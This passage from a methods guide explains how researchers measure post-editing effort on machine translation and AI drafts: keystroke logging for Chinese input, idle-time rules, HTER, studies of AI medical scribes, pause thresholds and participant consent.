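People who write Chinese usually type the pronunciation in Latin letters, and a program called an input method editor offers matching characters. The writer chooses from them by pressing a number key or the space bar, and the chosen characters replace the letters. An ordinary keylogger records these keystrokes but not the characters, so the researcher cannot reconstruct the text from the log.

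The missing characters also distort the timing data. Chinese has no spaces between words, and the space bar confirms a choice of characters. When one of the researchers behind Hylog typed a six-word Chinese proverb, Inputlog 9.5 treated it as a single word and reported 22 intervals between letters and none between words.

Logging the text on the screen solves only part of the problem. Translog-II has recorded both keystrokes and changes in the text since 2014, and the guide gives an example from Japanese. A translator typed four letters and pressed the space bar to write the character for "year". The keystrokes took 421 milliseconds, but the character appeared in the log 826 milliseconds after the first keystroke. Either figure could count as the time needed to write the character.

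Edit counts can also be misleading. In the guide's Chinese example, the log for the word "translation" contains eight insertions and six deletions. The translator deleted only one wrong letter, and the input method removed the other five symbols when it replaced the typed pronunciation with Chinese characters. A researcher who counted all six deletions as revisions would mistake the correction of one typing error for hesitation.

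Hylog combines both kinds of log. Inputlog records the exact time of each keystroke, and plug-ins for Word and the Chrome browser record changes in the text. The Word plug-in does this about twice a second. The software then compares each keystroke with the text on the screen. If they do not match, it checks for a known cause, such as a press of the space bar that confirmed a character, and corrects the combined log. It then divides the Chinese text into words so that the researcher can separate pauses within words from pauses between them.

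Crotti and colleagues tested Hylog by having two translators translate a leaflet about a heating pad from English into Chinese, then checking the results against screen recordings. The first translator confirmed characters 301 times. Hylog detected 300 of these confirmations and reported five that had not happened. For the second translator, it detected 82 of 86 and reported no false ones.

Testing with two people shows that the method works, but not how often it will fail with other users. The present version handles only simplified Chinese typed with Microsoft's input method, although about 80% of Chinese input goes through Sogou. Japanese would need further rules because it mixes several scripts. The makers of Inputlog offer a test version for Sogou but have not fully adapted its analyses to Chinese. For now, a study that compares Chinese or Japanese with European languages should rely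 on time per segment and treat keystroke counts with caution.

### One segment under five rules

Even a complete log is not enough to determine how long the work took. Suppose a translator corrects a 20-word segment, and the log contains the following events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Opens the segment |
| 9:00:18 | Starts typing |
| 9:00:30 | Presses the last key before a long gap |
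| 9:07:30 | Starts typing again |
| 9:07:50 | Leaves the segment |
| 9:21:10 | Opens the segment again |
| 9:21:25 | Leaves the segment |

The segment was open for 470 seconds on the first visit and 15 on the second, 485 in all. The program recorded no activity from the translator for 420 of those seconds. To get words per hour, the researcher multiplies the 20 words by 3,600 and divides by the number of seconds.

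| Rule | Seconds counted | Words per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the time | 485 | 148 |
| Count at most 300 seconds of any gap | 365 | 197 |
| Remove gaps longer than 300 seconds | 65 | 1,108 |
| Remove such gaps and ignore the second visit | 50 | 1,440 |
| Drop segments that took longer than 300 seconds | None | No result |

Removing the gap makes the same work look more than seven times as fast. It also makes the result depend heavily on the exact cut-off. A gap of 299 seconds would have counted in full, giving a speed of 198 words per hour, while a gap of 301 seconds would have been removed, giving 1,108. Capping avoids this jump, but it assumes that the translator worked for the first five minutes of every gap longer than that.

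Ignoring return visits is a mistake, since checking a sentence again is part of the work. Ignoring them also distorts comparisons if people return to segments more often in one condition than in the other.

Interruptions distort the recorded time for a whole study less than for a single segment, but the effect can still be large. Plitt and Masselot dropped every sentence that took more than five minutes. These made up 1.6% of the sentences but 22% of the recorded time, and some took up to three hours. If they were of average length, dropping them raised the overall speed by about 26% (0.984 ÷ 0.78 = 1.26). The comparison between conditions remains fair only if long interruptions were about equally common in both.

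### Rest, research or thought

Most editing time passes without typing, so it isn't safe to count every pause as idle time. In Plitt and Masselot's test, intervals of less than one second between keystrokes made up only 10% of post-editing time. The remaining 90% included reading, thinking and consulting references. Thresholds as short as one second are useful for studying hesitation while typing, the subject of *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research* (2026). An idle-time rule is cruder and only needs to find the gaps in which the editor probably stopped working.

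The 420-second gap in the example could have been a coffee break, or the translator could have spent it reading about a medical procedure to find the right term or discussing the sentence with a colleague. Plitt and Masselot found nothing in their long sentences, such as difficult source text, to explain the time. That makes interruptions likely, but it doesn't prove that every long gap was an interruption.

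A record of program switches helps distinguish these cases. If the translator switched to an online dictionary and came back seven minutes later, at least some of the gap was probably research. The *Dual T user testing dataset*, from a study of literary translation, separately reports time inside and outside the translation tool. Its participants could use a browser in all three conditions: Word, Trados Studio and a post-editing platform.

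Time spent on lookups should normally count as work, because the job requires it. Leaving it out can understate the time AI saves. Suppose a text takes 60 minutes in the editor and 20 minutes of lookups without AI, but 50 and 10 minutes with it. Editor time falls by 17%, while total time falls by 25%. Leaving lookups out can also overstate the saving, since translators may look up more terms when they doubt a machine translation. When marks on possible errors slowed down some translators of biomedical texts, Sarti and colleagues suggested that the marks had prompted time-consuming checks of terminology. Their program logged the editor but not the browser, so they could not confirm this from the log.

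Some research happens away from the computer, and a browser can be open while nobody is reading. A pause button lets participants mark their breaks, though some will forget to use it. At the end of the session, the researcher can also ask about unusually long gaps while participants still remember them. Time is also hard to assign when a participant starts an AI agent and works on another task while it runs, because the same minutes belong to both tasks.

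Since some gaps will remain unexplained, the researcher should report the results under several rules for counting them. A reasonable set would be to count all recorded time, to cap gaps at five minutes, and to remove gaps longer than two, five and ten minutes. The researcher should choose the main rule before seeing the results and apply it to both conditions. The choice of rule matters little if the AI saves about the same share of time under all of them, but the study has not established a saving that appears under only one.

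Sarti and colleagues removed gaps of more than five minutes between logged actions and report that this did not affect their findings. Their data set, on the model and data sharing site Hugging Face, gives each document's editing time with and without those gaps, so others can check this.

### Eight editors and 17,367 corrections

*Time Is Effort* used a page timer in Qualtrics to measure how long eight professional editors at the company Scribendi took to correct English sentences. The study used 5,789 sentences, each in three versions (the original and the outputs of two grammar-correction tools, GECToR and GEC-PD), which produced 17,367 corrections. The editors were instructed to make as few changes as possible and avoid rewriting.

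| Starting point | Seconds per sentence | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 31.16 | – |
| GECToR output | 26.82 | 4.34 seconds (14%) |
| GEC-PD output | 27.46 | 3.70 seconds (12%) |

The researchers discarded corrections that took more than 250 seconds, which left 17,033. They based the limit on the spread of times in their data and on an older study in which editors took three to six minutes per correction. But 250 seconds lies within that range, so the limit may have removed some slow but genuine work.

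Only 334 corrections, about 2%, exceeded the limit, but together they lasted at least 83,500 seconds. That would be about 15% of all recorded time if the averages in the table describe the corrections that remained, so it could matter how the long corrections were spread over the three versions. If editors had made about 110 more of them when editing GECToR's output than when editing the original sentences, including them would have cancelled the saving. There is no sign of such an imbalance, but ruling it out would require the number of discarded corrections for each version.

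A different editor corrected each version of a sentence, so nobody could reuse an earlier correction. But as at Migros Bank, this means that a difference in results between two versions could come from the editors rather than the versions.

Differences between editors cancel out over many sentences only if each editor handles a similar share of every version. If one editor always takes 40 seconds per sentence and another always takes 20, and the slower one edits 60% of the original sentences but 40% of the tool's output, the averages will be 32 and 28 seconds. The tool will appear to save four seconds per sentence, about what *Time Is Effort* reports, even though it saved no time. Editing more sentences would not correct this error if the shares stayed the same.

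Requiring a different editor for each version doesn't guarantee that each editor gets an equal share of all three versions. The researcher also has to rotate the versions among the editors, or at least compare each editor's times across versions. If most of the eight editors were faster with the tools, the saving would be much more convincing. The estimate of roughly four seconds is plausible, but with only eight editors it is less certain than the thousands of sentences make it look.

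*Time Is Effort* also uses the recorded times to build a score for other grammar tools. The score, PEET (Post-Editing Effort in Time), is a statistical model's estimate of how many seconds an editor will need, based on the length of the sentence, the number and type of edits, and whether the sentence needed correcting at all. Rewriting and punctuation changes were most strongly associated with longer times.

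The correlation between predicted and recorded times was about 0.57. The most accurate of the simpler models was wrong by 16 seconds per sentence on average, while the average correction took less than 30 seconds. That is too imprecise to predict how long one sentence will take, but it may be enough to compare tools over a large test set, where many of the errors cancel out.

Comparisons with human rankings gave mixed results. When six tools were tested on two sets of texts, the tools that people preferred tended to have shorter predicted editing times, but in two other comparisons, with 12 and 15 tools, they tended to have longer ones. One likely reason is that the researchers calculated the edits against corrections written without reference to the tool's output. If a tool rephrases a sentence well, the sentence then appears to need a lot of editing, even if an editor would have left it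 alone. The score cannot replace a timed study until somebody tests it against the times of new editors working with new tools.

### From time to throughput

The 74% gain in speed at Autodesk equals a 43% saving in time because the two percentages have different bases. At 1,000 words an hour, a text of 1,740 words takes 1.74 hours. At 1,740 words an hour, it takes one hour. The 0.74 hours saved are 74% of the new time and 43% of the old time.

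The conversion is exact for one person but can mislead when applied to an average. The Autodesk translator with the smallest gain in speed, 20%, saved 17% of the time, and the one with the largest, 131%, saved 57%. These two savings average 37%. Averaging the gains in speed first gives 75.5%, which converts to a saving of 43%. This figure is too high because large gains in speed raise the average out of proportion to the time they save.

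This may have affected the published figure of 43%. Plitt and Masselot also report that keyboard time made up 19% of the time for unaided translation and fell by 70%, while the rest fell by 31%. Together, these give a saving of about 38% (0.19 × 0.70 + 0.81 × 0.31). Rounding explains little of the gap, but the two figures may average over people and sentences in different ways. A company that wants to know how many hours it will save should compare the total hours in each condition for the same amount of work.

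The same problem arises within a single session. Suppose a translator completes two 20-word segments, one in 65 seconds and the other in 20. The speeds are 1,108 and 3,600 words per hour, which average 2,354. But the translator produced 40 words in 85 seconds, or 1,694 words per hour, and only this figure describes how much work gets done in an hour. The researcher should therefore add up the words and the seconds before dividing.

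### Testing the logger and accounting for missing data

A logger can fail without anybody noticing. The release notes for Inputlog describe a bug, since fixed, in which minimising the Word window stopped the program from updating its record of document length and cursor position. This also damaged the revision analysis. Participants may minimise Word to look something up, which many studies want to observe.

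Before the study starts, the researcher should record the screen while a colleague works through a fixed list of actions with the logger running. The colleague might type a sentence, paste another, undo it, accept a suggestion, minimise the window to consult a website, return to an earlier segment and then sit still for two minutes. Each action should appear in the log at the right time. The test should use the same versions of the editor and operating system as the study. Recording a few real sessions will also reveal habits missing from the list.

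Some logs will be missing or unusable. *Time, Edits, and Effort* (2026), a data set from a class of 32 translation students, contains 20 valid task records, so at least 12 of the students do not appear in the analysis. Such losses may bias the result. If the program tends to crash in long sessions, the slowest work will be lost, and if these crashes are more common with the AI switched on, the AI will look faster than it is. The researcher should report how many logs are missing in each condition and why. Sarti and colleagues mark missing data separately in their results so that a session without a log is not mistaken for one with zero keystrokes.

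### Consent and workplace surveillance

A program that records every keystroke may also record passwords and private messages. Participants need to know what the logger collects, in which programs, who will see the data and how to pause or stop it. The researcher can reduce the risk by recording keystrokes only in the editor and noting only when the participant switches to another program. In Sarti and colleagues' study, the translators took part voluntarily, gave informed consent and remained anonymous in the published data.

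Removing names may not be enough to protect participants. Crotti and colleagues mention that some security systems identify users by their typing rhythm, so anyone with another sample of a participant's typing might be able to recognise that person in a published log. For many analyses, researchers can publish the time per segment and the final text but withhold the exact keystroke times.

Consent is harder to obtain at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. The data could also affect their pay. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) reports that the French data protection authority fined an employer €40,000 in December 2024, partly for software that monitored people working from home. The software counted time as inactive if there was no keyboard or mouse activity for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. Arthur Cox's *Employee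 monitoring at work* adds that the company could deduct pay for inactive time unless employees justified it or made it up.

The limits are similar to the five minutes that researchers use. Mistaking seven minutes of research for rest makes a study's estimate less accurate, but at this company it could have cost somebody money. Employees who fear this may type needlessly or avoid looking things up, and the log will then no longer reflect their normal work. A researcher who studies a company's staff should therefore withhold individual logs from the employer, report only group results, and promise both in the consent form.

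## Measuring how much was changed

A researcher who has the machine's draft and the corrected text can measure how much the editor changed, even without a log. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns the draft into the corrected text. The best-known version, Levenshtein distance, allows inserting, deleting or substituting a character. The same calculation works with whole words.

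Suppose a machine translation reads "The patient should not take the tablets with food", but the source has no negation. Deleting "not" is one edit. The corrected sentence has eight words, so the edit rate is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%.

### From edit distance to HTER

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined translation edit rate (TER), the measure that most translation researchers now use. TER is the number of word edits needed to turn machine output into a reference translation, divided by the number of words in the reference. The edits can be insertions, deletions, substitutions or shifts, which move a run of neighbouring words elsewhere. A shift counts as one edit, however many words move and however far. Punctuation marks count as words, so a full stop would lower the rate in the example to 1 ÷ 9, or 11.1%.

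The edit rate depends heavily on the reference translation. In one of Snover and colleagues' examples, an independent translator wrote that Saudi Arabia "denied this week" information published in the American New York Times. The machine wrote "this week the Saudis denied" and left out "American". Turning the machine's sentence into the reference takes four edits in 13 words, a rate of 31%. But a person correcting the machine's sentence would only need to add "American", one edit in 13 words, or 8%. The other three edits change wording that was already acceptable.

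Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) avoids this problem by using a correction of that very output as the reference:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected text

Snover and colleagues tested the difference on 100 Arabic sentences that two systems had translated into English. The average edit rate was 49.6% when measured against the closest of four independent translations and 33.5% when measured against corrected versions of the output. Even for the corrected versions, their original formula divided the number of edits by the average length of the independent translations, because annotators could otherwise lower the rate by writing long corrections. Later studies often have no independent translation and divide by the length of the corrected text.

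Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to make as few edits as possible. Professionals in a productivity study usually get no such coaching, and may change a correct phrase because they prefer another. HTER calculated from their edits therefore measures what they changed, which can be more than the draft needed, or less if they missed errors.

HTER tracks editing time much better than a comparison with an independent translation does. In *Estimating post-editing effort*, by Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, five professionals each corrected the same 1,047 segments of machine translation into Spanish. The ranking of segments by editing time per word had a correlation of 0.30 with the ranking by TER against independent references, 0.69 with the ranking by HTER and 0.76 with the ranking by keystrokes per character.

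Those figures come from comparing each translator's edits with their own editing times. When the researchers compared each translator's HTER with the average time of the other four, the correlations fell to between 0.45 and 0.62. But a translator's own editing time correlated with that average only slightly better, at 0.58 to 0.63, because translators differ somewhat in which segments take them longest.

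### Edits and keystrokes

Edit distance and keystroke counts both measure technical effort, but they can give very different results. The deletion of "not" can be compared with a second correction, in which the translator shortens "The patient should take the tablets at the same time as food" to "The patient should take the tablets with food".

| | Deleting "not" | Replacing "at the same time as" |
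|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 1 | 5 |
| HTER | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Character edits | 4 | 17 |
| Keystrokes | 4 (Backspace) | 4 (select with the mouse, type "with") |
| Effect on meaning | Reverses the instruction | None |

The second correction has five times the edit rate, but a translator could make it in a few seconds without looking at the source. Before deleting "not", a careful translator would check the source and perhaps the manufacturer's leaflet, which might take minutes. As with the missing *geen*, the edits and keystrokes would not show this checking.

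Keystroke counts include edits that do not appear in the final text. If a translator changes "tablets" to "pills" and then back again, the edit distance is zero, but the log contains more than a dozen keystrokes. Such edits may partly explain why two of Scarton and colleagues' translators had similar average edit rates, 32% and 30%, although the second pressed 28% more keys per character. But keystroke counts miss work done with the mouse. Scarton and colleagues, whose program did not record mouse actions, suspect that one translator relied on the mouse more than the others.

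Some common ways of editing distort one measure or both:

- **Moves.** Moving "with food" to the start of the sentence is one edit in TER. Without shifts it is four, two deletions and two insertions. A translator can do it by dragging the words with the mouse, without a single keystroke, or by retyping them. Snover and colleagues concede that charging one edit for every shift is somewhat arbitrary.
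- **Pasting.** A translator who replaces a whole draft with a sentence from an earlier job may produce an edit rate near 100% with two keyboard shortcuts. The low keystroke count is accurate as a record of typing, but it misses the search for the sentence.
- **Complete rewrites.** Suppose a translator deletes a 20-word draft and types a new 20-word sentence, which happens to have 15 of the same words in the same places. The edit rate is only 25%, although the translator typed everything. If the new sentence is much shorter than the draft, the rate can exceed 100%, because every deleted word counts as an edit but only the remaining words count in the denominator.

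It is therefore best to report both measures and to count pastes separately. A high keystroke count with a low edit distance suggests abandoned attempts or retyping, and the log can show which.

### Different errors, different kinds of effort

In *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017) tested which types of error predicted each measure of effort, allowing for differences between people and between sentences. Thirteen professional translators and ten students corrected Dutch machine translations of English newspaper articles, producing 721 corrected sentences. Two of the researchers had marked the errors in the uncorrected translations and given each a weight from 0 to 4.

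Agreement errors, such as a verb that doesn't match its subject, predicted a higher HTER but none of the other measures. Coherence errors, where the text doesn't connect logically, predicted longer editing times but not a higher HTER. Each point of weight for a coherence error was estimated to add about ten seconds to a professional's editing time. Shifts in meaning predicted both HTER and the number of times the translator's eyes came to rest on the text.

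This fits the idea that some errors are easy to fix but hard to work out. The details are less certain, because some error types occurred only about ten times in the drafts and adding agreement errors barely improved the model for HTER. The translations also came from Google's older statistical system in January 2014, and participants changed over half of the text as measured by HTER. A newer system that makes fewer grammatical errors could produce a different pattern.

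### 90 million words at one company

Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, tested whether the amount of editing predicts time well enough for companies to do without timing. The data came from TranslateMedia, a translation company, and covered 90 million words that 879 linguists translated or revised in 11 language pairs between January 2019 and June 2021. The company's program calculated edit distance in characters, as a percentage of the text's length. It also recorded speed, leaving out any period of more than two minutes without activity.

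Terribile measured the correlation between post-editing speed and edits to the machine's output with Kendall's tau-b, which compares jobs in pairs. It was −0.367. Ignoring ties, the job with more editing was the slower one in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% if speed and editing were unrelated. When the edit distance also covered translation memory matches and repeated sentences, the correlation was −0.191, or about 60% of pairs. For English to Polish it was very slightly positive.

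These correlations look much weaker than those Scarton and colleagues reported, but part of the gap comes from the statistic. Kendall's measure usually gives values closer to zero, and −0.367 would typically correspond to about −0.53 on the scale they used. The company's records also mix many translators. If some translators work fast and edit a lot while others work slowly and edit little, the overall correlation can be weak even though each translator takes longer over heavier edits. Missing research time and technical faults in the recorded speeds probably weaken it further. The result is good evidence that edit distance is a poor guide to how long a job took, but weaker evidence about how edits affect one person's time.

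The middle half of post-editing jobs were done at 530 to 1,440 words per hour, and the middle half of ordinary translation jobs at 330 to 820. Post-editing was 66% faster on average, but the difference ranged from 7% slower (English to Swedish) to 130% faster (French to English).

A few extreme values could change the conclusion. For English to Polish, post-editing was 18% faster on average in the full data but 4% slower without the unusually fast jobs. One of those jobs supposedly ran at 9,721 words per hour, close to the limit for just reading both texts, although the translator had changed about a fifth of the text. Terribile concludes that post-editing was slower in the remaining 89% of jobs, but a lower average speed doesn't mean that every one of them was slower.

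The records also don't show that machine drafts caused the 66% gain. Managers and clients chose the service for each job, partly based on how well machine translation handled that kind of text. The texts they sent for post-editing tended to be well structured and repetitive, so they may have been quicker to translate even without machine drafts. The groups of linguists also differed, since only 22% of those who did ordinary translation also did post-editing.

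At the revision stage, a second linguist checked every translation to the same standard, and this check was 38% faster for post-edited texts. This is some evidence that the post-edited texts were easier to begin with, but better translations or less careful checking would also explain it. To separate these explanations, the company would have had to assign similar jobs to the two services at random.

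### Edits to AI-written medical notes

Recent studies of professionals editing the output of language models come largely from medicine. Many concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month trial with 31 physicians in California in 2024. The scribe's supplier divided the number of words added, deleted or substituted by the length of the finished note to give HTER without shifts. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unchanged.

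Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences between specialties may explain some of this variation, as may differences in how carefully physicians checked the drafts. In a separate sample of 356 drafts, the physicians found that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm. An unedited note may therefore be a good draft or one that nobody checked properly. Edit rates were available for only 960 of 7,545 notes because of technical problems.

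A careful doctor may change very few words to correct an important fact. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 1,804 edits by 73 clinicians and grouped them into 713 passages, of which 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders and 27.3% involved medication. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". That is two edits, or 1% of a 200-word note. Doctors also edit for reasons other than correcting AI errors. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they rewrite drafts to suit the norms of their specialty, and those whose notes face close billing and legal scrutiny spend more effort on editing.

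The share of the draft that survives can be especially misleading because it leaves out the text users add. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors deleted 2,274 of 44,589 AI-written words, so about 95% survived, but they also added 18,140 words, equal to 41% of the drafts' length. These counts are only approximate, since they would put the finished notes at about 60,500 words, while the reported total is 54,140.

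Whether a difference appears can also depend on the denominator. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors improve two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a language model and one by the patient's own doctors, without knowing which was which. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. But the model's summaries were longer, averaging 282 words against 226, so the same number of changes gave a lower percentage. The number of characters changed was 617 for the model's summaries and 782 for the doctors', a difference small enough to be due to chance.

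The total is more relevant than the percentage to the work per patient. Neither figure shows whether the editors saved time, because they had three minutes for every summary. Extra time spent reading can also cancel out time saved in writing. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used more than a tenth of the AI's draft kept about 86% of it and wrote their replies faster, but they spent longer reading before they acted, and the total time was about the same.

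### Paying people and ranking systems

Some translation companies use edit distance to set pay, but Terribile says the results do not support this. If pay rose in proportion to the edit rate, replacing "at the same time as" would earn five times as much as removing a mistaken "not". Translators would also have a reason to rewrite correct sentences, and would earn nothing for checking a sentence that needed no changes. Paying for working time avoids these problems, though the company then has to decide which pauses count as work.

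Edit rates are useful for ranking AI systems if the same people correct every system's output under the same instructions. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, the subject experts and the translation group both changed DeepL's output least and eTranslation's most, with Systran's in between. But the subject experts changed more of DeepL's output (13.8%) than the translation group changed of eTranslation's (10.6%), so comparing systems across the groups could have reversed the ranking.

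A system can also get a low edit rate because its errors are hard to notice. Researchers therefore need to count the errors left in the edited text before treating fewer edits as a sign of a better system.

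## Pauses and eye movements as measures of mental effort

A careful translator checks the source before deleting a mistaken "not" from a translation. The check doesn't add to the edit count, but it leaves a pause in the typing. Researchers use these pauses to estimate mental effort, assuming that people stop typing when they have something to work out.

People also stop typing for other reasons. They pause to read easy sentences as well as hard ones. Tired people and slow typists leave longer gaps between keystrokes, whatever the text. A colleague may interrupt, or the user may be waiting for an AI assistant to answer.

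Counterbalancing helps control for typing speed and tiredness, and a log of requests and answers shows when a user was waiting for the AI. Reading time is harder to separate out, because reading a confusing sentence is part of the mental effort the researcher wants to measure.

Steady typing doesn't prove that the work was easy. Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014) point out in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* that post-editors think while they type, sometimes without slowing down at all.

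### Pause ratios

The simplest measure is the pause ratio, the total pause time in a segment divided by the total time spent on it. O'Brien used it in 2006 to test whether sentences with features that cause trouble for machine translation, such as long noun phrases, also demand more thought from post-editors. O'Brien counted pauses of at least one second and found no significant difference in pause ratio between these sentences and others. Lacruz and colleagues considered this surprising, since pauses accompany difficult passages in ordinary writing and in translation. They suspected that the pause ratio might be too crude because it doesn't distinguish many short pauses from a few long ones.

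In 2012, they proposed a measure that takes this into account, and later work added a simpler one:

average pause ratio = mean pause length ÷ mean time per word

pause-to-word ratio = number of pauses ÷ number of words

The table compares two ten-word segments that each took 40 seconds, or 4 seconds per word.

| | Ten 2-second pauses | Two 10-second pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Pause ratio | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 |
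| Average pause ratio | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |
| Pause-to-word ratio | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |

Researchers who use these measures take a low average pause ratio and a high pause-to-word ratio as signs of greater effort, so the segment with ten short pauses counts as harder. The two measures largely provide the same information. The average pause ratio always equals the pause ratio divided by the pause-to-word ratio (0.5 ÷ 1.0 and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 in the table). If people spend about the same share of their time pausing in every segment, the average pause ratio adds nothing to the number of pauses per word.

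Lacruz and colleagues tested the average pause ratio on one professional translator, who corrected 15 segments of a software manual. They classed eight segments with at least four edits as demanding and five with at most two as less demanding, and left out the other two. The average pause ratio was 0.60 for the demanding segments and 1.34 for the less demanding ones. The pause ratio was 0.42 and 0.51 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

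This is weak evidence that the average pause ratio measures thought. Each edit gives the translator another chance to pause, so segments with many edits tend to have many pauses even if none of the edits is difficult. To limit this overlap, the researchers counted a word typed with hesitations between letters as one edit, but they still used edits to decide which segments were demanding.

The 2014 study provides a better test. Five master's students corrected English translations of Spanish talks. The study distinguished errors that an editor can fix without the source, such as "he drink the coffee", from errors that require it, such as "Helen Monica helps", where the reader cannot tell who is helping whom. The number of pauses per word was more closely related to errors that require the source. An editor has to change the text in both cases, so this result is harder to explain by the number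 of edits alone. But five students are too few to show how well it would hold for professionals.

Both measures fail when a translator changes nothing. Suppose a translator studies a ten-word sentence for 40 seconds and accepts it. The log contains a single 40-second pause, and the average time per word is 4 seconds, so the average pause ratio is 40 ÷ 4 = 10 and the pause-to-word ratio is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. By either measure, this segment took less effort than both segments in the table. The result would be the same whether the translator had checked every term or stopped paying attention. Researchers should therefore report unchanged segments separately, especially when studying how carefully professionals check good drafts.

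Studies also use the same name for different measures. Schaeffer, Carl and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Cognitive Translation Effort with Activity Units*, calculate their "pause-word ratio" from the total length of the pauses instead of their number, and leave out the time before the first keystroke. With this formula, both segments in the table would score 2 seconds per word if all their pauses came after that keystroke. A report therefore needs to give the formula as well as the name.

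### Where a pause begins

All these measures depend on the pause threshold, the length at which a gap in typing starts to count as a pause. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a translator working from scratch into Spanish typed "otros empleados" ("other staff"), stopping for about 0.94 seconds after the first letter, 3.8 after the second and 0.53 after the third. All the other gaps were shorter than 0.3 seconds. The five fixed thresholds in the researchers' database give three different pause counts for these two words.

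| Threshold | Pauses | Pauses per word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.5 seconds | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 or 2 seconds | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 seconds | 0 | 0 |

Long pause thresholds miss short hesitations, while very short ones count ordinary finger movements as pauses. In their 2014 study, Lacruz and colleagues proposed 300 milliseconds and rejected anything below about 200, because routine typing often takes 150 milliseconds or more per character. In the 2012 experiment, the average pause ratio distinguished the two groups of segments at thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, most clearly at 0.5.

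A fixed threshold treats fast and slow typists differently. For someone who typically takes 300 milliseconds between letters, a threshold of 300 milliseconds would count about half of all ordinary intervals between keystrokes as pauses. Recent proposals therefore adjust the threshold to each person's typing.

Bandaru, Carl and Ren compared several of these proposals in *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research*, using 478 translation sessions in ten language pairs. Most of the formulas start from a person's median interval between two characters within a word, or before the first letter of a new word. People typically took much longer before that first letter than before the space preceding it, so the researchers treated the space as the end of the previous word.

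The following table applies the formulas to two imaginary typists. The fast typist has medians of 120 ms within words and 250 ms before a new word, with a standard deviation of 200 ms. The slow typist's figures are 300, 600 and 500 ms.

| Threshold | Formula | Fast typist | Slow typist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respite | 2 × median within words | 240 ms | 600 ms |
| Task-segment pause | 3 × median before a new word | 750 ms | 1,800 ms |
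| Micro-unit delimiter | Median within words + 2 standard deviations | 520 ms | 1,300 ms |
| Production unit break | Longest 1 in 18 of all intervals | Depends on the full log | Depends on the full log |

A respite is a short, unintentional halt, and the other three thresholds are meant to pick out deliberate stops. A one-second gap would count as a task-segment pause for the fast typist but not for the slow one. The micro-unit delimiter depends on a standard deviation, which a few very long gaps can greatly increase, so one phone call could raise the threshold for the whole session. In the comparison, this threshold varied more between sessions than the others did.

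The researchers proposed the production unit break themselves. They assume that people write in chunks of about three words, with about six characters per word in English. One interval in every 18 should then be a stop for thought, so they count the longest 5.5% or so of intervals as pauses. This works for dividing a text into chunks, but it largely fixes the number of pauses in advance. If a researcher calculated the threshold separately for sessions with and without AI, pauses would make up the same share of intervals in both, even if people hesitated far more often in one. To compare conditions, the researcher should use one threshold per person for both.

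### How well the thresholds hold up

To check the formulas, Bandaru and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats the intervals in each session as a mixture of overlapping groups. Three groups consistently fitted best, which agrees with a theory that distinguishes fluent typing, unintentional halts and deliberate stops. However, a good fit doesn't prove that each group reflects a different mental process, since reaching for distant keys could also produce a group of slightly longer intervals.

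The formulas matched the upper of the two boundaries between the three groups much better than the lower one. Across sessions, the upper boundary had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the production unit break, 0.57 with the task-segment pause and 0.51 with the micro-unit delimiter. The lower boundary had a correlation of only 0.31 with the respite formula, and Bandaru and colleagues suggest that it mostly reflects noise in finger movements. This is reasonable evidence for separating deliberate stops from everything else, but little support for a precise line between fluent typing and brief halts.

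The researchers also compared the thresholds with eye movements. For the respite, the task-segment pause and the production unit break, the correlations with how long the eyes rested on words were moderate, ranging from 0.28 to 0.43. The highest was for the respite threshold, which is twice a person's normal typing interval. That correlation may mean only that slow typists also tend to read slowly. The calculation compares whole sessions, so it cannot show that people were thinking hard during any particular pause.

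All 478 sessions were translations from scratch, so the thresholds need to be tested on post-editing before anyone relies on them for it. Post-editors type much less, and many of their keystrokes delete text or move the cursor. The five keystrokes for *geen* are far too few to estimate how fast somebody types. A short typing exercise before the study would give a better estimate.

Post-editors also use their pauses differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found that after reading the source text, people translating from scratch read the translation next in 45% of cases and started typing in 54%. When post-editing, people read the translation next in 81% of cases and started typing in 18%.

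The same measure can even give opposite results in translation from scratch and post-editing. In *Literality and Cognitive Effort*, Lacruz, Carl and Yamada counted pauses of 300 to 500 milliseconds and compared the number per word with a score for how far English-to-Spanish translations departed from a word-for-word rendering. The correlation was 0.93 for translation from scratch and −0.93 for post-editing. They suggest that the machine had already solved the hard sentences, while editors searched the easy ones for hidden problems. For Japanese, the figures were 0.86 and −0.05. A correlation of 0.51 in the same analysis was not statistically significant, so the calculations probably rest on few data points. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a pause measure developed for translation works for correcting drafts.

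### What eye tracking adds and costs

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking. Software then identifies fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Researchers usually report the number of fixations, their average duration or the total time spent looking at each part of the screen.
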